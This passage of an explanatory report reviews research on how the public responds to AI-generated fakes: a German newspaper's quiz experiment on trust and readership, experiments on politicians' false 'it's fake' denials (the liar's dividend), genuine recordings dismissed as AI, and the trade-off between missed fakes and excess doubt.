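The best evidence on what people do after learning how hard fakes are to spot comes from readers of the Süddeutsche Zeitung, a large German newspaper based in Munich. In February and March 2025, 17,199 readers took a short picture quiz for *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025). About 94% of them were subscribers.

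Each reader received one of two quizzes at random. The AI quiz showed three pairs of pictures, each with one real and one AI-generated image, and asked whether the left, the right, both or neither was AI-generated. The comparison quiz showed real pictures and asked which countries they were taken in. Readers got 28% of the AI questions right, barely more than the 25% expected from guessing, and 88% of the geography questions. According to detailed results Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026, about 36% of readers who took the AI quiz got every question wrong and only 2% got all three right.

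| Outcome | Difference between AI quiz and comparison quiz |
|---|---|
| Concern about misinformation | 0.31 standard deviations higher |
| Trust in the Süddeutsche Zeitung, from 0 to 3 | 0.019 points lower |
| Average trust in six outlets and platforms, from 0 to 3 | 0.037 points lower |
| Stated willingness to pay for news | No reliable difference |
| Daily visits to the newspaper's pages, first three days | 2.5% higher |
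| Subscribers remaining after five months | 1.2 percentage points higher |

Trust fell for every source in the survey, including public television, the tabloid Bild, Instagram, TikTok and X. For the Süddeutsche Zeitung, the loss was statistically reliable but very small, equivalent to about one reader in 50 lowering their rating by one step. Its average rating had started at 2.91 out of 3.

The behavioral results come from about 6,000 participants whose answers the newspaper could match with its own records. The increase in visits was clear over the first five days but faded within weeks, and later estimates were smaller and not statistically significant. Nearly all of the increase came from people who already read the newspaper a lot, and light readers did not change their habits.

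The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. Based on the published averages, about 4.1% of the comparison group had canceled after five months, against about 2.9% of the group that took the AI quiz. Campante and colleagues describe this as a drop of about a third, but it amounts to fewer than 40 subscriptions, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points.

Campante and colleagues use a model to explain why people might trust a newspaper less and use it more. In the model, each news source is an imperfect signal of the truth, and people want a source less when its typical error (the variance of the signal) is larger. AI fakes add Δ to the variance of an ordinary source. A trustworthy outlet can check its material, so its variance grows by only αΔ, where α is between 0 and 1, and its lead over the ordinary source grows by (1 − α)Δ.

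Suppose the variance is 1 for a careful newspaper and 3 for a social media feed. If Δ is 2 and α is 0.25, the newspaper's variance rises to 1.5 and the feed's to 5. Readers are right to trust the newspaper a little less, but it has become more valuable relative to the feed.

The data fit this explanation without proving it. Visits rose among readers who found the AI quiz hard but not reliably among those who found it easier, as the model would predict. However, readers were not sorted into these groups at random. Campante and colleagues also checked whether people had returned because they enjoyed the quiz and wanted more surveys, but leaving out visits for surveys hardly changed the results. Gratitude is harder to rule out, since readers may have liked the newspaper for offering to teach them about AI, whatever they now thought of its competitors.

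The experiment also involved people who had already chosen a trusted newspaper, and one of the researchers works for it. Someone without such an outlet might respond to the same quiz by avoiding news altogether. In a February 2026 follow-up with a different sample, Campante and colleagues found no detectable effect on concern or trust. Almost everyone in that sample gave the newspaper the highest rating, so the participants were even less typical readers than those in the first experiment.

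The team has since registered a larger experiment, *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025), with about 150,000 of the newspaper's subscribers. One group received an article and quiz on spotting deepfake videos, another received an ordinary news article, and a third received no email. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the subject of deepfakes matters or any email brings readers back.

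Earlier research suggests that the pattern extends beyond one newspaper. *How News Coverage of Misinformation Shapes Perceptions and Trust* reports two American experiments in which reading news about misinformation lowered trust in news on social media but raised trust in print news. The proposed reason is that such coverage, which mostly blames social media, makes people value traditional journalistic standards more. In Germany, by contrast, trust fell even in the newspaper that people then read more. Many of the German readers had just failed a test using news pictures, which may have made them doubt pictures everywhere.

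### How the liar's dividend works

The legal scholars Chesney and Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage people gain by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The idea is that deepfakes made by other people help a guilty politician by making such a denial believable.

Suppose a voter thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician has made an offensive remark, and then a video of the remark appears. For simplicity, assume a video would certainly have surfaced if the politician had made the remark. The voter's conclusion then depends on how likely a convincing fake would be if the politician had not made it.

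| Chance of a convincing fake if the remark never happened | Chance that the politician said it, after seeing the video |
|---|---|
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 25% | 50% |

Guilty and innocent politicians both have reason to call such a video fake, so the voter learns little from the denial. But it may make the voter take the possibility of a fake more seriously, which moves them down the table. A voter who had never considered that possibility would be the easiest to move.

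In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested false denials of real scandals in five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Participants learned that one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a false denial that the researchers had written for the politician, while a comparison group read no response. One version of the denial stressed that nobody can know what is true anymore, and another blamed political opponents. Two of the experiments presented the scandal as either text or video, and the others used only text.

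| Politician's claim | Text, 2021 | Text, 2022 | Video, 2021 | Video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 | No reliable change | +0.14 |

The figures are changes in support for the politician, in standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move a typical participant from the middle of the comparison group to about its 58th percentile. In the 2021 experiment, 44% of those who read about the scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw either claim. Across the text experiments, politicians gained support among their own party's voters, independents and the other party's voters.

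The evidence for a liar's dividend is strong for written reports but weak for video, where one result in four was positive. Schiff and colleagues expected video to be harder to dismiss because people find it more believable, but the politicians' wording may also have contributed to the difference. In the video condition, they alleged that someone had made a deepfake, which is a bolder claim than saying a written story is false. None of the experiments tested audio recordings or photographs.

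The only positive result for video came from the later experiment, in November 2022. By then, 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. Growing awareness could have made the excuse more believable, but the later experiment also followed an election, when party loyalties are strong, and recruited people through a different website. Both experiments took place before anyone could generate a realistic scene from a text description. If the excuse failed in 2021 because people thought video was hard to fake, it may work better now.

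It is less clear that claiming misinformation helps politicians more than simply denying the story. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation won 0.10 standard deviations more support than apologizing. A plain denial won slightly less support than the claim of misinformation, but the difference was not statistically significant. The dividend may therefore come mostly from denying the story, which politicians could do long before deepfakes.

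Claims of misinformation changed belief in the scandal less consistently than they changed support for the politician. The earlier experiments found no reliable effect on belief. When Schiff and colleagues asked more directly whether the politician "really said" the words, 44% of the comparison group believed so, compared with 35% or 36% of those who had read a claim of misinformation. Some participants may have supported the politician for fighting back, whatever they thought had happened.

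Politicians' false claims of misinformation did not reliably reduce trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after such a claim than after an apology, but an apology confirms that journalists got the story right, so it may have raised trust. The experiments also tested only a single false denial, so they cannot show what happens when politicians make such claims every week for years.

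### Genuine recordings that people called fake

Claims that genuine footage is fake also come from people other than politicians protecting themselves. In 2021, police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making deepfakes of her daughter's cheerleading rivals vaping. According to Ternovski and colleagues, forensic experts later found no evidence of manipulation, and the officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". In January 2021, some of Donald Trump's supporters suggested that a video in which he conceded the 2020 election was a deepfake, though Trump had posted it himself. These supporters had a reason to want the video to be fake, but the officer apparently made an honest mistake.

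A guilty speaker can more easily dismiss audio as fake, because listeners have so little evidence to go on. Schiff and colleagues give the example of Jim Fouts, an American mayor who was recorded insulting women and Black people. In 2017 he dismissed the recordings as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts had confirmed that they were genuine. Voice clones have since become good enough that most listeners mistake them for the real speaker, so a similar denial would be more plausible today.

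People were still rejecting genuine videos as AI in 2026. *«Είναι AI»* ("It's AI"), an article on a Greek technology site, describes examples, including ones involving the carmaker Tesla and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu (Vlachakis, 2026).

After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of spreading AI-generated imagery and false narratives. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that he did not say which images he meant. Real and fabricated images can circulate together, so this does not prove that he was dismissing genuine footage. But nobody can check a claim that names no image, and viewers may apply it to any picture of the riots.

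Individual cases also cannot show how often people dismiss genuine media as fake. Reporters notice when a famous person calls a real video fake, but rarely when an ordinary viewer silently disbelieves one.

### Whether missed fakes or excess doubt does more harm

Some experiments give reason to worry about undetected fakes, because the fakes changed what viewers remembered and how they would vote. *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study of 443 participants in which an undergraduate used publicly available tools to make fake news items about two Irish politicians. Of those who read a fake story as plain text, 6% later "remembered" the event, compared with 14% for audio or video deepfakes and 25% for a better version made with a paid service. A fake recording of Simon Harris reduced participants' willingness to vote for him by 31%, but the fakes about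 Mary Lou McDonald had no such effect.

Recognizing a fake may not prevent the damage to its target. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports on experiments in the United States and the Netherlands in which deepfakes harmed politicians' reputations even among viewers who realized the videos were fake. Similarly, as the previous section described, some viewers still relied on a deepfaked confession after being warned. If fakes persuade people who know they are fake, making everyone more suspicious will protect the targets less than one would expect from the detection figures.

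The Irish study also supports the opposite worry, that people doubt too much. When asked at the end whether any of the stories were false, 76% to 78% of participants identified the fake one, but 33% also called a true story fake. Those who think excess doubt is the bigger danger can also cite the effect of warnings on the Romney clip and the fall in listeners' accuracy on genuine speech between 2021 and 2026. Their strongest argument is that deceptive fakes are rare, so even a small rise in false alarms is harmful.

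How much this matters depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Let L be the harm of believing a fake divided by the harm of rejecting a genuine item. If a warning raises the hit rate by ΔH and the false alarm rate by ΔF, and a share p of items is fake, it does more good than harm when

L > (1 − p)ΔF / (pΔH)

In experiments by Ternovski and colleagues, a warning about deepfakes raised the share of people who agreed that a video was fake by 11.2 percentage points for the deepfake and 10.4 points for the genuine Romney clip. If these figures applied generally and 1% of videos were fake, believing a fake would have to be about 92 times as harmful as rejecting a genuine video to justify the warning, or about 4 times as harmful if 20% were fake. Demands for money easily meet the 92-fold threshold, because someone who doubts a genuine demand can check it with a phone call. Nobody has measured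 the relative harm of the two errors for political news, and people who disagree about warnings may be assuming different values for it.

Others think both dangers are exaggerated, because people judge news more by its source and content than by how it looks. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes a 2020 survey experiment with 5,724 Americans, in which deepfakes were no better at fooling voters than other kinds of fake news. People doubted scandals that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. Similarly, *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* reports that 37% of the comments on the fake recording of the Sudanese general expressed distrust of the source, more than three times the share that mentioned AI.

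How much people worry about fakes is also a poor indicator of how often they encounter them. *Don't Panic Yet*, an essay on generative AI and elections, cites an eight-country survey in which 84% of respondents were worried about AI being used to create fake content. *Echoes of Doubt*, which is about AI literacy lessons, cites research finding that people encounter misinformation less often than many assume.

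Readers may not care much about individual pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency's photograph or a similar AI-generated image. The choice of image made little difference to how many people wanted the outlet's newsletter, even though some versions carried an AI label. This could mean people judge the outlet rather than the picture. But participants also had poor memory of where the picture came from, so many who saw the AI image may never have realized it was synthetic.

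There is good evidence that people rely on sources, but that doesn't mean both dangers are small. Even if deepfakes deceive no better than text, both may deceive many people, and the deepfakes of 2020 were much cruder than current ones. Relying on sources also improves judgment only if people trust the right ones. One of the Sudanese comments that expressed distrust attacked the presenter's "Jewish media friends". The recording really was fake, but the same prejudice would have led the commenter to reject a genuine one.

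Experiments that show how easily people doubt genuine media may exaggerate the problem by hiding the source. Schiff and colleagues cropped news banners out of their videos so that participants would respond to the politician rather than the broadcaster. The politicians' denials might have failed more often if the videos had shown a trusted broadcaster's name, and might have succeeded if they had shown a distrusted one.

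A newspaper's reputation also helps people trust its genuine photographs, but a bystander who films a riot or an air raid usually has no reputation that strangers can check. LeeYouk adds that dramatic synthetic images may raise people's expectations of what a disaster looks like, so that real footage seems unremarkable. One person LeeYouk interviewed already presumed that more and more of what appeared online was synthetic. Such a viewer is unlikely to believe a shaky genuine video from an unknown account unless a trusted outlet confirms it.
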